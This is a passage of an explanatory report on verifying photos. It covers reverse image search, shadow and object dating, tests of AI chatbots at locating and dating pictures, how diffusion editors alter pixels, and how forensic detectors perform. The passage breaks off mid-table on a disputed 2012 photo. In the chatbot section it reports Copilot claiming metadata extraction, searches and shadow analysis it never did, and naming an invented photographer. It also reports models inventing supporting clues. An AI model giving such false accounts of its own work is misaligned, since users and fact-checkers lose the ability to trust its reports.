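Online services use Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which Hany Farid helped to develop, to compare uploads with a list of codes for known child abuse images. It can recognise a listed picture after a resave, but it does not search the web, so it cannot help find where a news photo first appeared. Phone examiners use dHash in a similar way. MSAB's *Finding Similar Pictures with dHash Values* demonstrates a search that finds a second copy of a picture with a different file name and different MD5 and SHA1 codes.

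### What an earlier or larger copy establishes

A photo published in 2015 cannot show a flood from this morning. An earlier copy disproves a caption's false date, however plausible the caption is, as long as the date of the page it appears on is reliable. The copy only establishes the latest date the photo could have been taken, because the photo may be much older than the first copy anyone finds.

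Copies of a photo may also have conflicting captions. Snopes' *A Guide To Performing Reverse Image Searches* recommends watching for changes in the caption, since people often post a picture with several captions before one goes viral. The earliest caption is usually a better guide than the viral one, but it may also be wrong. A news agency's copy is more useful because it normally names the photographer, the place and the date.

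A larger copy is often closer to the source, because shrinking a picture discards detail that enlarging cannot restore. It may also include parts of the scene that a later crop removed, and comparing it with the questioned version can reveal an edit. Size alone does not prove that a copy is closer to the source, however, because AI enlargers invent detail.

A single photo is sometimes altered into several different fakes. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives the example of a billboard that Médecins Sans Frontières put up in Liberia as part of a campaign against sexual abuse. One altered picture of it circulated on WhatsApp in sub-Saharan Africa, and other altered versions carried racist, anti-immigrant messages in Sweden and Finland. An analyst who found only two of the altered versions would know that at least one was false, but would not know what the real billboard said.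 The organisation that put it up could confirm the original wording.

Analysts can conclude very little when a reverse image search finds nothing. According to Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, the main engines search only the public internet, so they can't find a photo from a private chat. TinEye may not have indexed a new picture yet. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engines often return no results. A newly generated picture and a genuine photo that an eyewitness has just uploaded both lack earlier copies.

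Published fact checks make reverse image search look more reliable than it is. Dufour's team found that nearly every fact check that mentioned a search reported a successful one, and suspected that fact-checkers left out failed searches.

Still frames from videos are particularly hard to trace because search engines do not reliably index the frames inside a video. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), researchers sent 16 frames from each questioned video to Google Lens and examined up to 160 results. They found the source video in 26 percent of cases. Text searches for the people, places and events in the video found it in up to 60 percent, even though they examined at most six candidates. An image search could easily miss a picture like the al-Zawahiri frame that USA Today ran with the wrong story.

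### Working out the place and time

Without a match, analysts have to rely on what the picture shows. Georgia Tech (2026) describes the method of Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate Google Street View pictures. Casapu starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, and then turns to vegetation, landscape and buildings. In one picture, a house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees resembling eucalyptus suggested northern Portugal or Galicia. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, a type common in Spain but not in Portugal.

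Satellite pictures and maps can confirm or refute a guess about where a photo was taken. Chrysidis and colleagues show a Community Note whose author compared an image on X with satellite imagery of the stated location and found that the building did not match. The image was AI-generated, but the same comparison would expose a real photo with a false location. The outline of a ridge can also be checked against the stated place, though it changes too slowly to help with the year. A tower under construction narrows the date to the period between the start and end of the work. Weather records can contradict a caption if the street is soaked and every nearby station recorded a dry day, although stations can miss a local shower.

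Shadows connect place and time through the height of the sun:

shadow length = height of the object ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

| Date | Midday sun in Madrid | Shadow of a 2-metre post |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 73° | 0.6 m |
| 20 March | 50° | 1.7 m |
| 21 December | 26° | 4.1 m |

A 4-metre shadow rules out midday in June but not the whole month, because the post casts a shadow of that length in June about five hours before and after midday. Midday shadows are also the same length at the March and September equinoxes, and at any moment a ring of places on Earth has the same shadow length. Shadow length is therefore better for testing a caption that gives a place, date and time than for working them out without a caption. The direction of the shadow helps if the analyst knows which way the street runs. Measuring the length requires an upright object, level ground and a correction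 for perspective.

Objects can also date a picture. Krawetz lists electrical outlets, which differ between continents, along with currency, calendars, clocks and computer screens. His date for the CD-copying workshop, early 2003, depends on the room being in Spain, because the film poster showed no year and he used the film's Spanish release date. The Spanish text would also have fitted Mexico, Venezuela or Argentina, and only one word on a bottle of alcohol pointed to Spain.

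He also assumed that the poster did not stay up long after the release. Without that assumption, the only firm latest date is 23 May 2007, when Krawetz downloaded the picture, and the range of possible dates widens from five months to more than four years. An object in a photo usually gives a firm earliest date, but a firm latest date has to come from a published copy or from something in the photo that no longer exists.

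### Tests of search tools and AI models

AI chatbots now attempt both tasks, finding copies and reasoning from clues. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center, which gave seven chatbots ten photos by professional photojournalists. A fact-checker could have found the place, date and photographer fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Only 14 of the 280 queries produced answers with all three details correct. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did best, but was completely right only slightly more than a quarter of the time.

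Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and then searched for that description, although it could fit many photos. One version of ChatGPT identified a kitchen with a collapsed ceiling, photographed after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, as war damage in Ukraine. Grok, the chatbot on X, placed a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia in Venice because somebody had "Venice Beach" on their shirt. Perplexity identified the same photo correctly from a number plate, the buildings and the muddy water, but failed on the other nine photos.

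Some answers described work that was never done. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot that had none, run three reverse image searches, analysed the shadows and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, but the photo showed an earthquake in Myanmar.

Every model also labeled at least one of the genuine photos AI-generated. GPT-5 did this to a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza, on the grounds that a thorough search had found no copy in the news. The search had missed a published picture, and a missing match is not evidence that a photo is AI-generated.

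Chatbots are better at recognising places. Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat said in April 2025 that the models had improved dramatically since 2023 at placing and dating images, but that people still had to check the results (Willison, 2025). GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports a trial that Bellingcat ran that August. Bellingcat staff used 20 of their own holiday photos and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than the model it replaced. Only AI Mode recognised the Dutch town of Noordwijk from a beach with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes, while GPT-5's more powerful versions chose France. Twenty photos are too few to rank 24 models precisely, but most of the models made something up at some point.

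In a larger comparison in 2026, the best model was nearly as accurate as human experts. Casapu and two other skilled players at Georgia Tech located 500 pictures each, with 96 percent accuracy, and the best model reached 90 percent. The models' explanations were much worse than their answers. James Hays, who led the project with Alan Ritter, believes that a model recognises the place first and then searches for supporting evidence, some of it fabricated. If so, an analyst can't count the listed clues as independent support for the answer and has to check each one against the picture.

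Models' scores depend on how precise the location has to be. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested models on both choosing the right country and identifying the street, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56 percent.

A photo's date is much harder to establish than its location, because a street can look the same on many days. Tonglet and colleagues tested a system for pictures that no search engine can find. It searches a collection of nearly 89,000 news stories for articles about the same place or event, and gives the three best matches to an AI model as clues. With the articles, the best of five small models named the exact place 35.5 percent of the time, up from 32.5 percent without them, and the exact date 4.8 percent of the time, up from 3.2 percent. Larger models may do better. The Tow Center also found that chatbots got places right more often than dates, which makes them least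 useful for exposing an old photo passed off as new.

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini about false claims, as an ordinary reader might, just before publishing its own findings. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok mistook a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said that footage of a fire in Glasgow matched a clip an Israeli outlet had posted in October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv as the location. ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini mistook a London march from September 2025 for one held in May 2026.

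OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that the versions on its website consistently debunked the same claims. But by then the models could find Full Fact's articles, and the charity had seen several models cite them to correct themselves. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated from its 39 errors.

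Chrysidis and colleagues found that volunteers who write Community Notes on X often support them with links to conversations with AI models, and that Grok is the system they mention most. A chatbot's mistake about a photo's date can therefore end up in a note meant to correct the caption.

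## Generative editing

A reverse image search rarely helps with a picture altered an hour ago, so the evidence has to come from the picture itself. With a generative editor, that evidence depends on whether the software replaced the pixels across the whole picture or only in the area the user wanted to change.

### From pixels to a latent and back

Most current editors are latent diffusion models. The user marks an area or, in chat-based tools, simply describes the change. The software then works in three steps:

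1. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent.
2. A diffusion model replaces the part of the latent that covers the area to be changed. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in small steps until they fit the description and the surroundings.
3. A decoder, another neural network, turns the whole latent back into pixels.

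The encoder has to discard a lot. An 8 by 8 pixel area holds 192 values (64 pixels in three colours). Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores 4 numbers for it, and FLUX.1, a newer family of models from Black Forest Labs, stores 16. That is enough for shapes, colours and typical textures, but not for the random noise of a particular photograph.

Developers train the two networks largely to minimize the squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one. Suppose noise has moved a pixel on a grey wall from 100 to either 97 or 103, and the latent is too small to record which. If the decoder outputs one of those values, it is right half the time and wrong by 6 the other half, so its average squared error is 18. If it always outputs 100, the squared error is 9. Training therefore favours the smooth value, which removes the noise.

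Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, derive the general rule:

variance of the original = variance of the rebuilt picture + variance that the latent did not record

The last term cannot be negative, so an ideal decoder never returns more fine variation than the original had. Real decoders are not ideal, and developers also train them to produce realistic texture, so they generate some grain. This grain does not match the camera's sensor fingerprint.

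The decoder processes the whole latent, including the parts that the diffusion model left unchanged. In one example from Nebioglu and colleagues, the user marked only a person's nose, but the skin around an eye also changed. To find the cause, the researchers encoded and decoded photos without editing them. This alone produced 97 percent of the change in fine detail that a complete edit causes in the background. In their ordinary edits, 43 percent of the total change lay outside the marked area.

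In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) measured how much generative editing changes pixels outside the marked area. Converted from their decibel figures, the typical change was about 6 to 10 brightness levels out of 256 for the FLUX.1 models and 11 for Stable Diffusion 2. For Stable Diffusion XL it was about 32, mainly because it discolours the whole picture. A change of 6 levels is hard to see, but it is larger than most of the traces that forensic tools measure.

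### Patched edits and full regeneration

Some generative editing tools copy the generated area back into the original photograph, leaving every pixel outside it unchanged. The result is a patched edit, which resembles a splice except that the pasted content comes from a model. Photoshop's Firefly tool works this way and blends the border of the patch. Other tools output everything the decoder produced, which is called full regeneration. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) notes that chat-based tools often do this by default.

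A patched edit and a fully regenerated one can look the same but leave very different traces:

| Method | Patched edit | Full regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| ELA | Patch may be brighter, darker or no different | No original area left to compare with |
| Double compression, JPEG ghosts, shifted grids | Old traces survive around the patch but not in it | Old traces are lost everywhere |
| Sensor fingerprint | Missing in the patch | Missing or badly damaged everywhere |
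| Perspective, shadows, reflections | Original geometry around the patch | Nearly the same geometry, redrawn |

Most older methods look for a region whose history differs from that of its surroundings, such as a patch added to a photo. Full regeneration gives all the pixels the same recent history, so these methods have nothing to compare. Even if the original photo was saved twice as a JPEG, the decoder's output contains none of the gaps that those saves left in the frequency values. If somebody then saves the output as a JPEG, the whole picture has been compressed only once.

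A generated patch looks like any other pasted object on an ELA map. The map of a fully regenerated picture should mostly show texture. It could resemble the map of a photo straight from the camera, and an analyst might take this as a sign that the picture was unedited.

These are deductions, not measurements. The benchmark by Mareen and colleagues and *GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) score neural networks and give no results for ELA, JPEG ghosts, or shadow and perspective tests on generated edits. Measurements support the row on sensor noise. Nebioglu and colleagues found that an ordinary latent-diffusion edit destroyed the match with the sensor fingerprint even in the background, and that putting the original background back restored the match.

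The geometric tests still work after full regeneration because they do not rely on pixel history. An analyst can also still compare the image with an earlier copy, but the pixel values will differ everywhere, so the analyst has to look for the area where the content differs.

### Finding the edited area

Mareen and colleagues made 271,788 altered pictures from 3,124 photographs with six models, namely Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and three versions of FLUX.1. For Stable Diffusion 2 and the FLUX.1 models, they kept both the fully regenerated picture and a patched version of the same edit, so they could measure the effect of patching alone.

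They tested eight localization networks as their developers had released them. Three worked well on patched edits: CAT-Net, which reads JPEG compression history, TruFor, which uses a learned noise pattern, and MMFusion, which combines several forensic signals. These are the F1 scores of the first two when the edit replaced an object:

| Editor | CAT-Net, patched | CAT-Net, regenerated | TruFor, patched | TruFor, regenerated |
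|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The collapse of CAT-Net is the clearest evidence that full regeneration removes compression history. The newer editors made little difference to CAT-Net, but they lowered the scores of TruFor and MMFusion on patched edits. MMFusion's score fell from 0.73 on Stable Diffusion 2 to 0.59 on FLUX.1 dev.

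TruFor appears to do slightly better than CAT-Net on regenerated pictures, but part of the advantage may come from guessing. A network that tends to mark prominent objects will sometimes be right when editors replace objects. Mareen and colleagues also made edits in rectangles at random positions, which seldom coincide with an object. On regenerated pictures, TruFor averaged 0.22 when the edit covered an object and 0.08 when it covered a random rectangle. On patched FLUX.1 dev edits, it fell from 0.73 on objects to 0.58 on random rectangles, while CAT-Net rose from 0.87 to 0.92, as expected of a network that relies on compression instead of content.

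These figures are probably higher than an analyst would get with pictures from the internet. Uploading a picture can destroy the compression traces that CAT-Net relies on. Mareen and colleagues also averaged F1 over altered pictures only, so the figures don't count false alarms on unaltered ones.

### Judging the whole picture

Other detectors give one score for the whole picture. Researchers train them on real photographs and fully AI-generated pictures. An edit that regenerates the whole picture leaves generated pixels everywhere, so these detectors might catch the edits that localization misses.

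With older editors, several do. Mareen and colleagues tested 17 of them on fully regenerated pictures and measured the AUC (0.5 is guessing):

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | Three FLUX.1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| PatchCraft | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| RINE-ITW | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| UnivFD | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.69 |

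Eleven of the 17 exceeded 0.8 on at least one of the Stable Diffusion models, but only four of those stayed above 0.8 on all the FLUX.1 pictures. The test used the same photographs and marked areas for every editor, so the drop is due to the editor. FLUX.1's larger latent is a plausible reason, because it preserves more of the original picture.

PatchCraft loses its lead on compressed pictures. Pandolfini and colleagues reprint earlier results for Stable Diffusion 2 in which PatchCraft's AUC fell from 0.98 on uncompressed pictures to 0.66 at JPEG quality 80 and 0.60 at quality 60. A detector by Riccardo Corvi and colleagues stayed at 0.99 or above in the same test.

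Pandolfini and colleagues trained three detectors only on wholly generated pictures, then tested how well they detected edited ones, using 337,272 edited and 30,620 real pictures from three collections. The best detector, based on a general-purpose vision model called DINOv3, got an AUC of 0.86 on BR-Gen, a collection with many large edits. On fully regenerated pictures from the first TGIF collection, its AUC was 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.92 for Stable Diffusion XL, and fell only slightly when the pictures were compressed at JPEG quality 60. On the FLUX.1 edits from TGIF2, its AUC was 0.52.

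That collection had equal numbers of patched and regenerated pictures. When a network is tested on two equal groups of fakes against the same real pictures, the combined AUC is the average of the AUCs for each group. If the network had reached 0.9 on the regenerated half and 0.5 on the patched half, the combined AUC would have been 0.7. The network must have failed on regenerated FLUX.1 pictures too, unless it ranked patched edits as less suspicious than real photos.

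Pandolfini and colleagues also compared results by editor:

| Editor | Average share of the picture edited | AUC of the DINOv3 detector |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, BrushNet, PowerPaint, MAT | 56.4% | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1 (three models) | 5.5% | 0.41 to 0.45 |

The scores in the table fall as the edits get smaller, so they do not establish the proposed explanation that FLUX.1 and Firefly score low mainly because of the high quality of the generated textures. All three networks were close to guessing when the edit covered less than 5 percent of the picture. The DINOv3 network did as well as on wholly generated pictures only when the edit covered about 65 percent. The size of the edit and the editing tool both matter, but only the test by Mareen and colleagues separates their effects, because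 it kept the size constant.

### What the detectors respond to

Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors that flag an edited picture are responding to the edit itself. They edited each of 30,000 real photographs with one of three latent-diffusion models, which regenerated the whole picture. They then made a third version by restoring the original pixels outside the edited area. The edited area is identical in the second and third versions, so a detector that recognises generated content should flag both. The researchers saved all three versions with the same JPEG settings so that detectors could not rely on differences in file format.

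They ran 14 published detectors and two commercial ones, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, which they tested on 1,000 pictures each. Half the pictures in each test were real, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent:

| Detector | Accuracy, full regeneration | Accuracy, background restored | Edited pictures caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4%, 10.2% |
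| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2%, 12.0% |
| Corvi and colleagues | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0%, 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9%, 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5%, 64.9% |

The last column shows that the detectors' 55 percent accuracy came from labeling almost every picture "real", not from guessing. Hive Moderation wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the real photos and missed about nine in ten of the restored edits. Its "fake" label is therefore still useful evidence, but its "real" label gives almost no information about whether somebody changed a small part of the picture.

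To find out what the detectors had been using, the researchers took the pictures apart. They ran the detector by Corvi and colleagues on versions that combined real and generated parts in different ways:

| Picture | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Real photo | 1% |
| Real photo, only encoded and decoded | 91% |
| Fully regenerated edit | 89% |
| The same edit with the real content put back in the edited area | 88% |
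| The same edit with the real background restored | 11% |

The detector responds to the trace that the decoder leaves across the picture. It flagged photos with no generated content about as often as real forgeries. With the edited area hidden, its accuracy was 94.9 percent, slightly higher than the 94.2 percent it got with the whole picture. A correct verdict of "fake" therefore doesn't show that the detector found the edit.

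A classifier given only a simple hand-made measurement of the background, the amount of detail at each scale from coarse to fine, separated real photos from regenerated ones with an AUC of 0.941. Colour statistics from the background gave 0.612 and texture statistics 0.658. All three fell to exactly 0.5 once the original background was restored, because the real and regenerated photos then had identical backgrounds.

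Models with a lossier latent leave a stronger trace. The detector by Corvi and colleagues was 95.1 percent accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 edits, 91.7 percent on Stable Diffusion XL, 88.2 percent on FLUX.1 and 54.8 percent on RePaint. RePaint edits pixels directly, without an encoder or decoder, and leaves the background untouched. Four editors are a small sample, but the order fits this explanation.

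Nebioglu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the statistics of edited pictures differ from those of real ones, then no detector can be more accurate than:

highest possible accuracy = ½ + √(D ÷ 8)

They prove that restoring the background lowers D as long as the background contributes enough to it, which in their tests held for edits of up to about 80 percent of the picture. But a lower D reduces only the upper limit on detector performance, and when D is 2 or more, that limit is 100 percent or higher and rules nothing out. The proof explains why whole-picture detectors lose evidence, but does not show that every detector must fail.

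Other tools can find this kind of edit. A picture with its original background restored is a patched edit, and CAT-Net located patched edits with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.89 in tests by Mareen and colleagues. Nebioglu and colleagues, who did not test CAT-Net or TruFor, write that classical methods such as the sensor fingerprint fail on restored pictures because the background matches the camera again. This is true of a test that compares the whole frame with the camera, but a test that examines each region separately looks for a region where the fingerprint is missing. Many edits in their collection may still be too small for such a test, since the median edit covered 4 percent of the picture.

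They also understate how well B-Free does on edits that cover up to 20 percent of the picture. They say it collapses to chance there, with a score of 56 percent, but that figure is the share of edited pictures it caught. By their own calculation, it also correctly passed 98 percent of the real ones. A detector that flagged pictures at random with the same 2 percent false-alarm rate would catch only 2 percent of the edited ones. B-Free still misses almost half of these small edits, so a pass from it doesn't show that a picture is unedited.

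People also seem to notice the decoder's trace. In a study with 153 participants, 63.8 percent of the answers on regenerated pictures correctly called them edited, compared with 56.2 percent on the restored versions. Participants called 28.4 percent of the real photos edited. Restoring pictures of faces lowered the rate of correct answers from 70.6 to 55.1 percent, but the rate hardly changed for indoor scenes without faces. This is probably because people notice small distortions in a face, even when the edit is somewhere else.

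### Genuine photos that pass through a neural network

Encoding and decoding a real photo was often enough to get it flagged, even though nobody had changed what it showed. The detector by Corvi and colleagues flagged 91 percent of such photos, DDA flagged 94 percent, and even SPAI, which relied more on the edited content, flagged 61 percent. A photo that somebody passes through an AI editor only to adjust its colours could also be flagged. Phones that run a generative model when zooming may cause similar errors, though Nebioglu and colleagues did not test phone photos.

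AI upscaling, which people use to sharpen small or blurry pictures, rewrites every pixel. In tests by Mareen and colleagues, it reduced CAT-Net's F1 score on patched edits from 0.87 to 0.07 or less and TruFor's from 0.78 to about 0.21. Ordinary resizing to the same dimensions lowered CAT-Net's score by no more than 0.14. Among the whole-picture detectors, PatchCraft's AUC fell from 0.95 to about 0.5 and B-Free's only from 0.92 to about 0.85, while one detector trained on pictures collected online improved.

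A blank localization map therefore means little if somebody has upscaled the picture. A warning from a whole-picture detector also means little unless the analyst has ruled out that the photographer or a later user ran the file through AI software for an innocent reason.

### Retraining on regenerated pictures

Some differences between regions remain after full regeneration, because the diffusion model builds the edited area from random numbers, while the rest of the picture is a decoded version of a real photo. A neural network may be able to learn to detect this difference from examples.

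Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor and MMFusion on regenerated pictures from Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. TruFor improved greatly on new pictures from the same editors. Its F1 scores for edited objects were:

| Editor | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.25 | 0.82 |
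| FLUX.1 Fill | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Edits made with FLUX.1 are the hardest for whole-picture detectors to catch, but they were the easiest to localize after retraining. Mareen and colleagues found that the visual quality of the edits did not explain this, and they leave the question open.

The improvement hardly carried over to editing models missing from the training data. MMFusion, retrained only on FLUX.1 object edits, scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on other FLUX.1 object edits, but 0.20 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 2. The network had apparently learned to recognize FLUX.1 output rather than features common to all generated regions. An analyst therefore can't assume that the retrained network will work on a picture edited with an unknown model.

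Retraining also strengthened the bias towards objects. In one picture, the researchers regenerated a random rectangle in the background, which visibly changed a sign. TruFor, retrained on object edits, instead marked a tennis racket that nobody had edited. The training pictures contained no edited tennis rackets, so the network had learned a general tendency to mark prominent objects rather than memorizing rackets.

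Adding random rectangles to the training data reduced the bias. Mareen and colleagues also report a stricter score, the overlap between the marked and altered areas divided by their combined area. With the added rectangles, MMFusion's average on this score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for random rectangles and from 0.55 to 0.62 for objects. The bias matters because a forger may want to change the background, such as a street sign that identifies a city.

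### Retraining on patched edits

Training on new data seems to carry over better for patched edits. Dou and colleagues built GIFTBench from 115,013 altered pictures, covering splices, copied regions, removed objects and AI edits. Existing localization networks, tested without retraining, had F1 scores from 0.09 to 0.30 on the AI edits. TruFor, for example, scored about 0.2 on AI edits and 0.6 on splices. Networks trained on one kind of edit and tested on another mostly missed altered areas and seldom marked untouched ones, so a tool that fails on an unfamiliar kind of edit typically produces an empty map.

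The researchers then trained TruFor on GIFTBench and tested it on twelve other collections. They compared it with a version trained on CASIA v2, an older set of splices and copied regions. The average F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.56, but the change varied greatly between collections:

| Test collection | Kind of edit | Trained on CASIA v2 | Trained on GIFTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | Splices and copied regions | 0.721 | 0.642 |
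| NIST16 | Older manual and software edits | 0.321 | 0.164 |
| AutoSplice | Patches from DALL-E 2 | 0.320 | 0.917 |
| CocoGlide | Patches from GLIDE | 0.204 | 0.603 |
| BR-Gen | Patches from several AI editors | 0.085 | 0.574 |

The three AI collections account for almost all of the gain. Without them, the average over the other nine rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, and the new training lowers the score on some older collections. BR-Gen is not a strict test of transfer because it shares several editors with GIFTBench, including Stable Diffusion XL and PowerPaint. DALL-E 2 and GLIDE are better evidence, since Dou and colleagues used neither. On patched edits, a network can therefore learn cues that work for more than one generator. GIFTBench does not score fully regenerated pictures separately, so these results are little evidence about them.

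Like Mareen and colleagues, Dou and colleagues calculated F1 only on altered pictures. They did measure false alarms for their own system, ForenScope, which classifies whole pictures as altered or real and also maps the altered areas. Its AUC averaged 0.935 on the eight collections that also contained real photos. Its localization F1 averaged 0.67 on nine collections, compared with 0.63 for the best existing network with the same training.

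Nebioglu and colleagues had less success retraining whole-picture detectors. One network they trained on fully regenerated edits was 95.2 percent accurate on such edits but 56.7 percent accurate when the original background was restored. With equal shares of both kinds in the training data, it was 88.8 percent accurate on fully regenerated edits and 68.1 percent accurate on restored ones. On restored FLUX.1 edits, which were not in the training data, the mixture raised its accuracy only from 54.1 to 57.8 percent.

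Further training on the wrong kind of edit can make a detector worse. When the researchers trained B-Free further on fully regenerated edits, its accuracy on the restored ones fell from 81.1 to 62.8 percent, because the decoder's trace was the easiest thing to learn. They estimate that ten times as much training data adds only 7.5 percentage points, and conclude that detectors need a different design, such as one that learns to judge each small part of a picture. GIFTBench's results support this, since the networks that did well there had learned from maps of the altered pixels.

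### Learning to ignore the decoder

*DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) built the distinction between decoded and generated pixels into its training. The study first compared the fine detail in four kinds of small patches: real, real but decoded, generated, and regenerated by the same model. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, decoding made real patches resemble generated ones, so the amount of fine detail in a patch is a poor guide to whether a model invented its content.

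Their network learns from pairs of patches, each 64 by 64 pixels. During training, it adjusts itself to give similar outputs to both members of a pair and different outputs to patches from the opposite category:

- A patch from a real photo forms a pair with the same patch after a model has decoded it without changing its content. The network learns to ignore the decoder's trace.
- A patch from a generated picture forms a pair with the same patch after the same model has generated it again. The network learns what the model's own output has in common, whatever it depicts.

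The training, which used about 2.15 million patches, also concentrates on the most confusing examples, such as a decoded real patch that closely resembles a generated one. The trained network produces a map that replaces the learned noise pattern in existing tools such as TruFor and MMFusion, which then combine the map with the ordinary picture.

On pictures from the TGIF collection, this replacement improved localization by at most 28 percent for shapes of edited area that were absent from the final training. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos also report that it works on generators the network had not seen. The tools still needed retraining on regenerated pictures, but the approach addresses the cause that Nebioglu and colleagues identified, because a network that ignores the decoder's trace cannot use it as a shortcut.

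## Cases where a forensic verdict was checked or contested

Analysts who examine a questioned picture rarely learn whether they were right. In a few well-known disputes, the source photographs, the camera's raw file or a statement from a person involved later emerged. The first six cases are ordered roughly from best to least documented, and the last three are fakes from 2026.

| Case | What people disputed or asked | What decided it |
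|---|---|---|
| Basra composite, 2003 | How many pictures went into it? | The two source photographs |
| Rachael Ray magazine photo, 2003 | Retouched, or assembled from parts? | The photographer's statement |
| "Gaza Burial", 2012 | One exposure or several? | The camera's raw file |
| MH17 satellite pictures, 2014 | Are the dates and contents true? | Mainly dated satellite images |
| Zawahiri videos, 2006 | Was he in the room behind him? | Nothing so far |
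| "Napalm Girl", 1972 | Who took it? | Nothing so far |
| Levy Armstrong arrest, 2026 | Was she crying? | An earlier post of the same photo |
| Trump bowing to Xi, 2026 | Did he bow? | Live footage |
| Trump and Xi on the tarmac, 2026 | Who stood behind them? | A news photo and footage |

Famous disputes are not a fair sample of forensic work, because a case in which everybody accepts the pixel evidence rarely makes the news.

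### Walski's composite

Krawetz had both of Brian Walski's source photographs, so he could check every result. He rebuilt the fake by overlaying the two photographs in GIMP, a free image editor, with the join beside the soldier. Walski had apparently enlarged the photograph that supplied the soldier, then recoloured the result and altered the sky.

Krawetz also analysed the composite as if the sources were unknown. The best clue, visible without software, was a squatting man in white who appears twice, once behind the soldier's leg and once in front of his knee. The copies differ slightly, as they would if Walski had enlarged one. The metadata listed no camera but contained Adobe fields, and the quality estimate was about 72 percent. Those two findings relate only to the last save and don't show whether the crowd was altered.

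Principal component analysis came closest to the truth. The software treats each pixel's red, green and blue values as a point in space, finds the line along which the points spread out most, and colours each pixel by its distance from that line. Blocky JPEG damage stands out in the resulting map. Krawetz saw three regions: a heavily resaved sky, the soldier with the people to his left, and the rest of the crowd. His reconstruction divides the picture the same way.

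Krawetz's combined results, taken at face value, suggested eleven or more layers, but he put the minimum at three and called the details inconclusive. He blamed the heavy recolouring, small size and low resolution for false positives. An analyst without the source photographs could have said confidently that the picture had been manipulated, but not how many photographs the crowd came from.

### Rachael Ray and the limits of an admission

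Krawetz proposed a sequence of edits to the Rachael Ray photo, based partly on its noise. Her legs and the window behind her had the bumpy noise of an ordinary photograph, while her face, arms and upper chest were smooth. Her belly had noise in the middle but not along the sides, so he concluded that somebody had narrowed her waist, probably with Photoshop's Liquify tool. The wall was smooth except right beside some apples, which suggested that somebody had selected the wall and brightened it. From the ELA map, he judged that the photographer's web address was added last.

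The photographer, Eric Cahan, wrote in a comment on Krawetz's blog that the magazine had retouched his picture. His comment supports the general finding and rules out one of Krawetz's alternatives, a body assembled from several people. It does not confirm the narrowed waist, the brightened wall or the choice of tool.

In March 2024, after a family photograph of the Princess of Wales raised suspicion, a message signed by her included an apology and an acknowledgement that she occasionally experimented with editing. PolitiFact reports that a palace official described the changes as minor. The message confirmed that somebody had edited the picture, but an analyst would need the unedited file to check whether the changes were minor.

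### Hansen's "Gaza Burial"

On 20 November 2012 the Swedish photojournalist Paul Hansen photographed a funeral procession in an alley in Gaza City, with mourners carrying two children killed by Israeli missiles. The picture became the World Press Photo of the Year in February 2013. *Digital post-production, the photographic document, and truth* (Jolly, 2013) describes its "cinematic feel", as if a film director had lit the scene. That May, Krawetz wrote in a blog post that the picture was a composite.

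A Photo Editor, a photography blog, set out his points, and its readers soon offered innocent explanations for them. The table also draws on Hansen's own account:

| Trace | Krawetz's reading | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
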